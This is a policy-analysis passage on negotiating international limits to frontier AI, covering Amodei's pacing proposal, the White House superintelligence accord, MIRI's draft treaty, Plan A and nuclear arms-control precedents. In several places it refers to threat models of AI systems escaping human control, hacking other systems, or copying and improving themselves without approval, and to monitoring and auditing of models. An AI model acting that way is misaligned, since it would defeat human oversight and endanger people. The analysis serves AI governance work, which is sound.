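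Others doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. A leading company, like a leading state, has reason to favor a freeze because it would keep its lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei supports restrictions on chip sales to China, so the complaint had some basis. In Bonn, the minority in each government wanted roughly what foreigners were demanding, whereas most of the Americans who want to slow AI down want to keep the chip controls that Beijing wants removed.

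### What a company can promise

A company can make some promises faster than its government can. It can let evaluators watch a training run next week, while Congress might need years to require such access. The company also knows which experiments it is running and can stop one without telling officials what the experiment was for.

Anthropic has gone beyond its first commitment. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also began waiting 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on the next one's abilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, reports that outside evaluators had begun work and proposes laws to make such measures compulsory.

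The law Amodei wants would make companies wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait, between a sixth and a quarter of that, is probably a fair measure of what competition allows a willing company to do alone. Anthropic's measures are also easy to reverse. Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

China would gain little from one American company's restraint. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI continued, OpenAI would soon define the American frontier. Even a promise by all the leading developers would be fragile. If five of them each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping their word, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. In practice, one company's breach would tempt the others, so their decisions would not be independent. Amodei himself says self-regulation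 is not enough, because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger everyone.

A joint promise also raises a problem under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. A coordinated slowdown could look like a cartel. Amodei wants the government to grant waivers. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a new law to start work on safety, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. He is right about sharing safety methods and admitting evaluators, but limits on how fast each company may improve its products are the part of a joint promise most likely to need the government's permission.

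Only a government can make newcomers comply, punish a company that cheats, speak for its armed forces or relax export controls in return for Chinese restraint. But the US government can't yet promise that every American AI company will respect a cap, because Congress has passed no law that sets one. Until Congress does, the government would have to bargain with the companies before it could offer China their compliance.

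### The White House accord

The closest thing to such a domestic bargain is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

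Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor would also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed. The companies also promised controls to keep their models from hacking into other systems, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.

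The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open who will choose the auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method. Companies could therefore all claim to comply while measuring different things. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

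None of the signatories agreed to train less or more slowly, so the accord gives Trump nothing to trade for a Chinese limit. It could still help prepare for one. If the companies get used to auditors in their laboratories, an international inspector would be less of a shock. The text allows that governments may later turn the steps into law, and companies that already follow them would have less reason to object.

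The accord is less helpful for the US-Chinese incident channel because it has companies report serious incidents to their own boards. Triolo told VOA that the channel depends on companies first reporting such incidents to their own governments. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state government within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A report that took two weeks to reach Washington through the state would be too late for a hotline. China has required network operators since November 2025 to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, although an AI system that misbehaves inside a laboratory might not count as one.

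The technical staff Triolo envisioned, whether at existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies, would need legal authority to demand information from companies. So even the small agreement of September requires some domestic lawmaking, or at least a promise by companies to contact the government before consulting their lawyers.

### Scientists and former officials

Unofficial talks let people explore a deal without committing their governments. Diplomats call these talks track two, or track 1.5 when serving officials attend in a private capacity. The participants are advisers by the definitions above. They can't agree to a deal on their countries' behalf, but they can find out what the other side might accept and work on technical problems before official talks begin.

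Private talks between scientists have a respectable record from the Cold War. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings on nuclear danger, proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground tests. By December the idea had reached Khrushchev, who offered to accept three such stations on Soviet territory. But the two governments still disagreed over inspections, so the 1963 test ban treaty didn't cover underground tests.

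In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor nuclear test sites in both countries, which the two governments had not managed to do. By July, American seismologists were recording near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. The Reagan administration was unwilling to negotiate a complete test ban at the time. The project showed that Moscow would admit foreign instruments to one of its most secret areas, a year before it accepted on-site inspections in the INF Treaty. Gorbachev's policies had made both the monitoring and the inspections possible, so it is hard to say how much the scientists changed his mind.

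There is less evidence of such effects on AI. Scholars and former officials from Brookings and Tsinghua University have discussed military AI since 2019. Biden and Xi's Lima statement sets the kind of limit that such groups discuss, but it was already US policy. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, another series, brings together leading Western and Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted that rule.

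The Chinese participants often have close ties to the state, which makes them better messengers but less free to criticise its policy. An American who hears an encouraging remark can't be sure whether it is a personal opinion or an official's message. Practical work is easier to judge. For example, American and Chinese researchers could test a method of monitoring AI chips on a small data centre in each country, as the seismologists tested their instruments. American export controls might cover some of the equipment. The researchers would need permission from both governments, so a refusal would also be informative.

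## Two parties, a few, or all: how the number of parties changes the deal

American and Chinese researchers could test a monitoring method in two data centres without involving anyone else. But if their governments agreed to limit AI, a third country could keep building what they had given up. The two governments would have to decide whether to bring that country into the talks, where it would make its own demands.

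### What a third party adds

James Sebenius, who had worked for the American delegation to the UN law of the sea conference, pointed out in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that negotiators can choose the parties as well as the terms. Adding or removing a party can create, widen, narrow or destroy a bargaining range. The earlier ten-unit example shows how.

| Parties | Value of a deal | What they need between them | Surplus |
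|---|---|---|---|
| A leader that needs 9 and a follower that needs 2 | 10 | 11 | None |
| The same two, with a third party that adds 3 and needs nothing | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| A leader that needs 4 and a follower that needs 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| The same two, with a third party that adds 1 and needs 3 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| The same two, with a third party that adds 1 and needs 6 | 11 | 12 | None |

In the second row, the newcomer might be a group of rich countries that a race would also endanger. A deal is worth 3 units to them, and they can transfer some of that value to the original pair as money or technology. If the three parties share the surplus equally, as Nash's rule implies, the newcomers give up 2.33 units and keep 0.67. In the last two rows, the newcomer demands more than it contributes, so the original pair should leave it out unless the deal can't work without it.

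A third party can also change the terms without joining. For example, it could promise to supply the follower with chips if the talks fail. If this raises the follower's no-agreement value from 2 to 3, the leader's share of the ten units falls from 6 to 5.5.

The conference on the law of the sea was an extreme case, in which more than 150 states tried from 1973 to 1982 to settle fishing, naval passage and seabed mining in one package. Most found something in it they wanted. The United States liked the rules on naval passage but refused to sign because of the rules on mining. Large negotiations are also slow because every party has to deal with every other. Two parties form one pair and five form ten, while the 193 members of the UN form 18,528.

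### Ten states and a small coalition

There is no world government to force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be worth keeping for each member. The economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines what this means for pollution. His reasoning applies to any harm that falls a little each time another state restrains itself.

Suppose there are ten identical states. A state that restrains itself loses 1 unit and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. No state will restrain itself alone, since it would lose 1 and gain only 0.3. If all ten do it, each loses 1 and gains 3, a net gain of 2.

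A coalition of k states is worth 0.3k − 1 to each member. That is negative for three members and first becomes positive at four, when each member nets 0.2. The six outsiders get 1.2 each without contributing. The four stay together because, if one left, the remaining three would lose 0.1 each and give up too, so the one that left would get nothing. But no fifth state wants to join, because it would net 0.5 inside the coalition and gets 1.2 outside. A larger coalition would lose members for the same reason until four remained. The ten states together then gain 8 units out of a possible 20.

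The size of the coalition depends on how much each state's restraint helps the others.

| Benefit to every state from one state's restraint | Members of the coalition that holds | Net gain to a member | Gain to an outsider | Total gain to all ten | Total if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 3.5 | 5 |

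A treaty attracts many members only when there is little to gain, so the treaty with the most members achieves the least. A large membership is therefore weak evidence that a treaty changes much.

Governments can get around this by rewarding members or penalising outsiders. In the main example, joining always leaves a state 0.7 worse off, because it gives up 1 and gets back 0.3 from its own restraint, so any penalty above 0.7 would bring in all ten states. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, and every UN member eventually joined. Access to advanced chips could serve the same purpose in AI if the countries that control the supply were willing to withhold chips from outsiders.

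### When one developer can cause the harm

Barrett's example describes AI-enabled crime fairly well. If developers in eight out of ten countries add safeguards, criminals have fewer models to misuse. The example is less apt for a system that escapes human control, because a single developer could build one. Restraint by nine capable states would be worth very little if the tenth went ahead.

Barrett discussed problems of this kind in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Smallpox was one. The disease could spread again from the last country that had it, so rich countries had good reason to help pay for vaccination in poor ones. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. But every government wanted to be rid of smallpox, while some want the most powerful AI they can get.

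To adapt the example to this case, suppose that holding back still lowers a capable state's payoff by 1, but that every state gets 3 if all the capable ones hold back and nothing if even one doesn't. A state then has no reason to leave a complete coalition, since leaving would reduce its net gain from 2 to zero. Nor can a capable state outside the coalition get the benefit while it builds. But each state needs to be confident that the others will hold back. If there are n capable states and each of the others independently holds back with probability p, a state's expected net gain from holding back is 3pⁿ⁻¹ − 1.

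| Capable states | Confidence a state needs in each of the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 89% |

This is the trust dilemma with more players. If a state also expected a private gain of 1 from building, it would need 67 percent confidence in a single rival to hold back, and 96 percent in each of nine. With a private gain of 2 or more, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the states would again face a prisoner's dilemma.

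A deal could in principle start with very few parties, because states without chips or researchers don't appear in the calculation. An agreement between the United States and China would be easiest to reach while they are the only two that matter, and they would have to bring in other states before those states caught up.

### How two powers wrote the non-proliferation treaty

The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is a precedent for starting with two parties and adding the rest. Ireland began pressing for such a treaty in 1958, but made little progress until the superpowers settled a dispute over an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet. Moscow objected to the plan, which would have given West Germany a share in the weapons. Washington had dropped it by the end of 1966, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The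 UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

Coe and Vaynman call this collusion in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Neither superpower wanted its allies to have the bomb, but each was more willing to restrain them if the other did the same. Together they could then press states outside both alliances. On this account, the other signatories were mostly responding to a bargain the two superpowers had already struck.

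The treaty promised the others civilian nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate about disarmament. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Verdier explains why the superpowers also made separate deals. A standard offer was enough for states that had little use for the bomb. States that would find the bomb harder to give up needed extra help or threats, and some wanted so much that the superpowers did better to leave them out. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and soon afterwards dropped a plan to buy a French plant for making bomb material, after Washington called its military and financial support into question. India never joined, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

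This sequence would suit AI in one respect, since Washington and Beijing could settle the main terms without 191 delegations in the room. But the precedent is misleading because the superpowers kept their own weapons and asked others to accept a restriction that hardly affected them, whereas a cap on training would restrict the two sponsors most. The nuclear regime has also worked only because no single exception was fatal. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all have nuclear weapons, and the treaty still holds for nearly everyone else.

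### Agreements among a few

Smaller groups have made agreements that allow for a buildup by an outsider. At the London Naval Conference of 1930, France and Italy refused to accept new limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to such limits anyway, with a clause allowing any of them to exceed its limit if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened its security. An AI cap could similarly rise automatically when a country outside the deal came close to it. That would reassure the members, but if the danger comes from the technology rather than the rival who owns it, raising the cap would increase the danger.

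The INF Treaty of 1987 had no such clause. It eliminated American and Soviet medium-range missiles but left China free to build its own, and by 2018 China had many. When Trump announced that year that the United States would leave, he complained mainly that Russia had cheated, but also that the treaty did not bind China. A two-party deal can start without a third country and still become hard to sustain as that country grows stronger.

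It may be impossible to bring the third country in on terms that suit everyone. In June 2020, when American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna to discuss what would follow the New START treaty, the Americans put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. The next month, the Chinese official Fu Cong replied that China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. Trump's officials kept asking for Chinese participation for months, and their insistence nearly lost the United States and Russia a deal they both wanted. The treaty was two days from expiring when Biden and Putin extended it in February 2021.

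China is reluctant partly because its arsenal is much smaller. *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* (Kang) reports that China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. A proportional cut would keep China in third place. An equal cap of 1,550 deployed warheads, the figure in New START, would let China expand, but it might not satisfy the United States, whose two rivals would be allowed 3,100 between them. If the United States wanted to match Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted to match the United States, both could be satisfied only if China had no warheads.

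AI powers could run into the same problem. Two countries can agree to be equal, but with three, each has to consider what the other two could do together.

### Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen

New START expired in February 2026. American officials want any replacement to include China, which the Pentagon expects to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). On 19 November, a few hours after meeting Xi separately, Trump held his first joint meeting with Xi and Putin.

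*APEC Summit LIVE* (Mithun MK and Fathima Zahra H, 2026) billed the meeting as one about Ukraine, Iran and AI. The four points of the declaration that followed cover UN reform, refined petroleum supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. It refers to an "in-depth exchange of views on the current international situation", so the leaders may have discussed AI during their hour and a half together, but they published no commitment on it.

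This time the governments' accounts agree. The title of the White House's version, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), lists the countries in a different order, and Ozimek found that this ordering was the key difference between the versions.

The three countries promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. This was a real change for China, which had avoided three-way nuclear talks for years, but a dialogue doesn't limit any weapons. Beijing still says the two larger powers must make deep cuts first. Kang reports that Xi also proposed a mechanism for the three to communicate in a crisis. Adding a party is easier when the agreement requires little of it.

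Russia matters more for a rule on AI in nuclear command than for a cap on AI training, so the new dialogue would be an obvious place to ask Putin to join Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

Smaller states fear that Trump, Xi and Putin want to divide the world into spheres of influence and decide matters such as Ukraine's future without the people concerned, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). A great-power deal on AI would raise the same suspicion, particularly if it limited what other countries could build.

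### MIRI's coalition

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide halt would do that. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

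The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, and a quarter of what Scher and colleagues estimate DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom can refuse. Smaller runs are unsupervised.

To enforce this, members would have to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 100,000 of them would take less than three hours.

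Scher and colleagues want every country to join because they expect outsiders to catch up quickly. They think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, about four times as long. That would be enough time to recruit other countries but not to do the decades of safety research that MIRI thinks may be necessary.

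They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, largely because such research increases the number of parties that could train a given model. Each year, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 chips could do that in about a week. Developers in dozens of countries could then train it without needing permission.

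### Who would run the coalition

The draft gives control to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Both must agree to Council decisions, and each can veto what the coalition's technical staff propose. The Council can also amend the treaty without a vote of the other members, who may only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues say this reflects where power over AI lies, and that a small council can act quickly. They leave room for others to join the Council.

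A mutual veto protects the two founders from each other, but it also complicates challenge inspections, the short-notice visits to suspicious sites that the Council approves. Read literally, the consensus rule would let either founder block a visit to its own territory. Each founder could still discover a breach without the Council, through its own intelligence agencies and its inspectors at declared sites.

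Countries that refuse to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb it. The other members would promise not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain open to attack if it resumed dangerous work.

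These terms would frighten a small country much more than a large one. Forcing China or the United States to hand over its chips when it withdrew would risk a war. Threats against Russia, India or France would also be hard to believe, because all three have nuclear weapons. The penalty for staying out would therefore have to be mainly restricted access to chips. Scher and colleagues accept that withdrawal rules are difficult to enforce, citing North Korea's departure from the non-proliferation treaty.

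MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to wartime alliances between enemies, mainly the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan. Non-proliferation agreements try to keep a weapon from spreading, whereas this coalition would keep anyone, including its own leaders, from building one at all.

The comparison helps to explain why rivals might cooperate despite great sacrifices, but both alliances formed after an invasion, when the enemy was obvious. The danger from AI is still disputed, and the companies that create it also earn money for the members. MIRI acknowledges that critics may not see AI as a clear or external threat and expects the threat to become clearer. The examples also suggest that such cooperation is fragile. Chinese Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941, more than four years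 before the war against Japan ended.

### Building the coalition in stages

Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign their treaty. They describe six stages that might lead to it, which they offer as an illustration, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What happens | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A joint declaration on responsible AI, no first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, early work on verification | The United States and China, with first conversations among others |
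| 2 | Secure channels, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems, notice of large training runs | The United States and China, with voluntary reports from others |
| 3 | Negotiation of the ban, and trials of methods to check how chips are used | The same two, with further countries making commitments |
| 4 | The treaty takes effect | As many countries as possible |
| 5 | Safety research and preparation for superintelligence | All members |
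| 6 | Careful development of superintelligence | All members |

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to a channel for AI incidents, a second-stage measure, but not to the first-stage declaration on cyberattacks. They had also not agreed to report their most powerful systems or give notice of training runs. These would be useful next steps because two countries could try them without waiting for others, and the reporting forms could later serve as a model for everyone.

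The move to the third stage is much bigger than the two before it, because the parties go from sharing information to giving up the most valuable technology they have. MIRI notes that arms control has often advanced in steps. However, many dialogues have never gone beyond talking.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different proposal in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a story about how the United States could handle superintelligence well, with technical supplements. The forum essay *total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes the plan as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal between the United States and China. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

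The fullest short account is *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan. In the plan, an American president proposes joint regulation and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each can audit. The planners think they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to become decisive.

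Development then continues under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time. Existing companies still train the models, and people everywhere can use them. In the mid-2030s the two governments pause when systems are about as able as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on safety before going further.

Plan A is meant to be temporary. Alexander expects any deal between rivals to collapse eventually, as the START treaties and the nuclear agreement with Iran did. Hidden chips become more dangerous with time, and cheaper training would let more people evade the rules. In Gan's model of the response window, discussed above, a pause like Plan A's reaches the limit of how long it could hold much sooner.

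According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, the planners rejected a complete and permanent pause, which they call Plan S, mainly because they think it would break down within a few years or decades and couldn't stop every secret project in the meantime. They are not very sure of this choice. In the discussion under its announcement, the AI Futures Project side called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better".

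### Other countries in the two plans

In Plan A, the rest of the world joins later. Other countries follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says including them is a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because no other country can do much with AI. MIRI expects outsiders to catch up within a couple of years, and this disagreement matters a great deal for how many parties the deal needs. Alexander may be right as long as the two powers control all the chips, because a country that can't get chips can't use more efficient training methods either, until ordinary computers are good enough to run them.

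| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | The capability of models, under a ceiling that rises |
| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | Nations, "weighted by bargaining clout" |
| What other countries get | Security and access to AI for permitted uses | Data centres, models and a share of the wealth |
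| What happens to those that refuse | No AI chips, then sanctions or attack | Little, since they lack the chips to compete |
| How long it lasts | Until superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps decades | Until about 2040 |

Under the plan, as quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, developers may not use a training practice if a weighted majority of nations considers it unsafe. The paper objects that this is hardly an agreement, since it only gives powerful countries good information on which to base their threats.

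Weighted votes can also produce odd results. Suppose the United States has 45 percent of the votes, China has 40, and all other countries have 15 and vote together. Any two of the three then form a majority, so when the United States and China disagree, the countries with 15 percent decide. If the American share rises to 51 percent, nobody else's vote matters. Since nobody can measure bargaining power exactly, the two powers would probably fight hard over small changes in the weights.

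The plans also differ in what happens when the two disagree. Under MIRI's draft, the ban stays in place. Under Plan A, a practice apparently stays legal until a majority condemns it, so laboratories can continue it while governments are divided. A government that fears AI would prefer MIRI's rule, while one that fears falling behind would prefer Plan A's.

In the discussion under the announcement, one participant wanted to keep new methods secret so that fewer people could build superintelligence, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know any very efficient method and could run it in secret. Secrecy would limit the capable parties to two, but they would be the two best able to hide a project. Plan A instead makes research public, so everyone can see the danger but can also copy the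 methods.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman doubts that the two main parties could behave as the plan requires. He argues that the plan assumes America can direct companies as China does and China will be as open to auditors as America is. He thinks that being able to see what a rival does would not solve the commitment problem. The planners know that the initial treaty is the weak point, and *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* lists its failure first among the plan's seven possible obstacles.

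Both plans therefore depend on the same two governments wanting a deal before anyone else's consent matters. That order seems right for a limit on the most capable systems. A few other countries could make the limit last longer, but none could replace either of those two governments.

### What the wider forums have produced

The UN has instead tried to start with all its members. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which all 193 members can take part. It scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. To get the members' agreement, the drafters excluded military uses and provided for the meetings to end with a non-binding summary by the chairs.

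Even so, the United States objected. A White House official told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had already found that American and Chinese policy statements disagree on the role of bodies like the UN. The panel may still help negotiators if governments on both sides accept its account of the danger.

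Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have run longer. They began informally in 2014 under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons, which has 128 parties. In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They have not yet agreed on a treaty, and the current group of experts is due to report by the review conference scheduled for November 2026.

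The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. If each of 128 countries independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be only 28 percent. In practice, a few military powers do most of the blocking, and the rest could agree among themselves. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks in New York on autonomous weapons, with Russia among the three. The convention did ban blinding lasers in 1995, but no army relied on them yet, whereas several armies already use weapons with a good deal of autonomy.

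A series of summits on responsible military AI avoided the consensus rule by letting each government decide whether to sign. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more specific document, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of about 85 countries signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them, even though the principles were still not binding. Support fell as the texts became more specific, roughly as one would expect from Barrett's example.

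At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in that city, and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal appeals to developing countries that want models, training and computing power. The organization would mainly share technology and coordinate rules, and would not cap what anyone builds.

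Such an organisation could help China recruit other countries to a limit it had already agreed with the United States. The United States is unlikely to leave that job to a body in Shanghai, and China would have similar doubts about one in Washington. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem in 1968 by giving inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, which had existed since 1957. AI has no equivalent agency yet, so the United States and China would have to agree on a new one or, as in MIRI's draft, run one themselves.

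## Third parties: allies, suppliers, middle powers and states left out

Most countries have no AI programme that could rival America's or China's and no part in the talks between them, but they can still change what a deal is worth. A third party (an actor outside the negotiation whose interests or actions affect its outcome) can supply something a negotiator needs, such as chips or a missile base. It can host a data centre that a signatory wants to hide from inspectors. It can use trade to reward a government for signing or punish it for refusing. It may also continue the restricted work and eventually become the next competitor.

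### British and French missiles, 1981 to 1987

Allies can add to one side's strength without joining the negotiations, as they did in the talks that produced the INF Treaty. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most West European capitals. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Europe and to offer negotiations at the same time. Only the Americans and the Soviets took part when talks opened in Geneva in November 1981, but Britain and France had nuclear missiles of their own that could hit Soviet territory.

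Moscow wanted a lower American limit to make up for British and French missiles, a demand that Schroeder (1987), in *Arms control and British and French nuclear forces*, traces to the start of SALT in 1969. In October 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only about 420 SS-20 warheads in Europe. The Soviets attributed the same number to Britain and France, according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988). Equal totals for the two sides would therefore have left the United States with none. A month later Washington also proposed 420 warheads, but as a worldwide ceiling for each superpower that did not count British and French warheads.

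Moscow had a reasonable case for counting British and French missiles, and Washington had one for refusing. A French warhead would have done as much damage to Minsk as an American one. But Washington couldn't bargain away French missiles, and the British and French arsenals were too small to replace the American protection that West Germany wanted. Britain and France refused to have their missiles counted at all. Time's *Diplomacy* quotes President François Mitterrand as saying of an earlier offer, "This Soviet demand is very old. I will remain deaf." Most Western analysts thought Moscow was trying to divide the alliance.

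Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the demand in stages. In October 1985 he declared the British and French forces "off the ledger" (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012, *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*), but within days his negotiators in Geneva were asking for compensation again. In January 1986 he offered to remove all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe if Britain and France did not build up their forces and the United States did not supply other countries with missiles of that range or longer. The supply condition would have threatened Britain's plan to buy American Trident missiles, which Schroeder expected to raise its strategic warheads from 128 to as many as 512. After the Reykjavik summit, Soviet spokesmen said that a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles would revive the demand, according to *Reykjavik and European Security*. Gorbachev dropped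 it on 28 February 1987 but reserved it for later talks.

The treaty therefore eliminated the American and Soviet missiles and left the British and French ones alone. Bohlen and colleagues explain that Moscow trusted the long-range weapons that deterred the United States to deter Britain and France too. A few hundred allied warheads mattered when the Soviets were bargaining over a few hundred of their own, but much less next to the 10,000 or so in their strategic arsenal. An AI power could similarly ignore a small programme in a country allied with its rival if it kept enough computing power under the deal to respond. This would be harder if the deal required it to dismantle its largest data centres.

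### The countries with the missile bases

Washington also needed allies to get the Soviets to agree. Its leverage was the threat to deploy missiles, which it could carry out only if five European countries accepted them. West Germany refused to be the only host of missiles of this range on the continent, so NATO planned to put cruise missiles in Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands as well. The Soviets hoped protests in those countries would stop the deployment without their having to make a concession. They walked out of the talks when the missiles began to arrive in November 1983, returned in 1985, and eventually chose to scrap their own missiles rather than face NATO's.

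Britain was both a host and a nuclear power. Barton, in *"The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies"?*, describes it as central to the allied debate in 1981 over what the Americans should propose, though it had deep misgivings about the position they chose. An ally can therefore influence the terms before talks begin.

Once the treaty was ready, the superpowers needed the host countries' cooperation again, because inspectors would have to visit bases on their territory. Three days after the signing, the American secretary of state signed an agreement with the five NATO hosts to allow Soviet inspections, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia accepted American inspectors. West Germany also owned 72 older missiles that carried American warheads. The Soviet Union wanted them eliminated, but the United States insisted that a bilateral treaty could not cover them. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved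 the dispute on 26 August 1987 by promising to dismantle the missiles if the superpowers scrapped theirs. The US Department of Defense notes that his promise was not part of the treaty.

An AI deal could use both methods. A British or Japanese laboratory with its own models resembles the French missiles, since Washington doesn't control it, and its government could make a parallel promise, as Kohl did. An American company's data centre abroad is more like an American missile in Italy. It should count towards the American limit, and inspectors would need the host country's permission to enter.

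### What chip suppliers could refuse

The American AI industry depends on a few companies in allied countries. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all AI processors in a couple of plants, according to MIRI. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the market for the fast memory these processors need. Japan supplies production equipment and materials such as silicon wafers.

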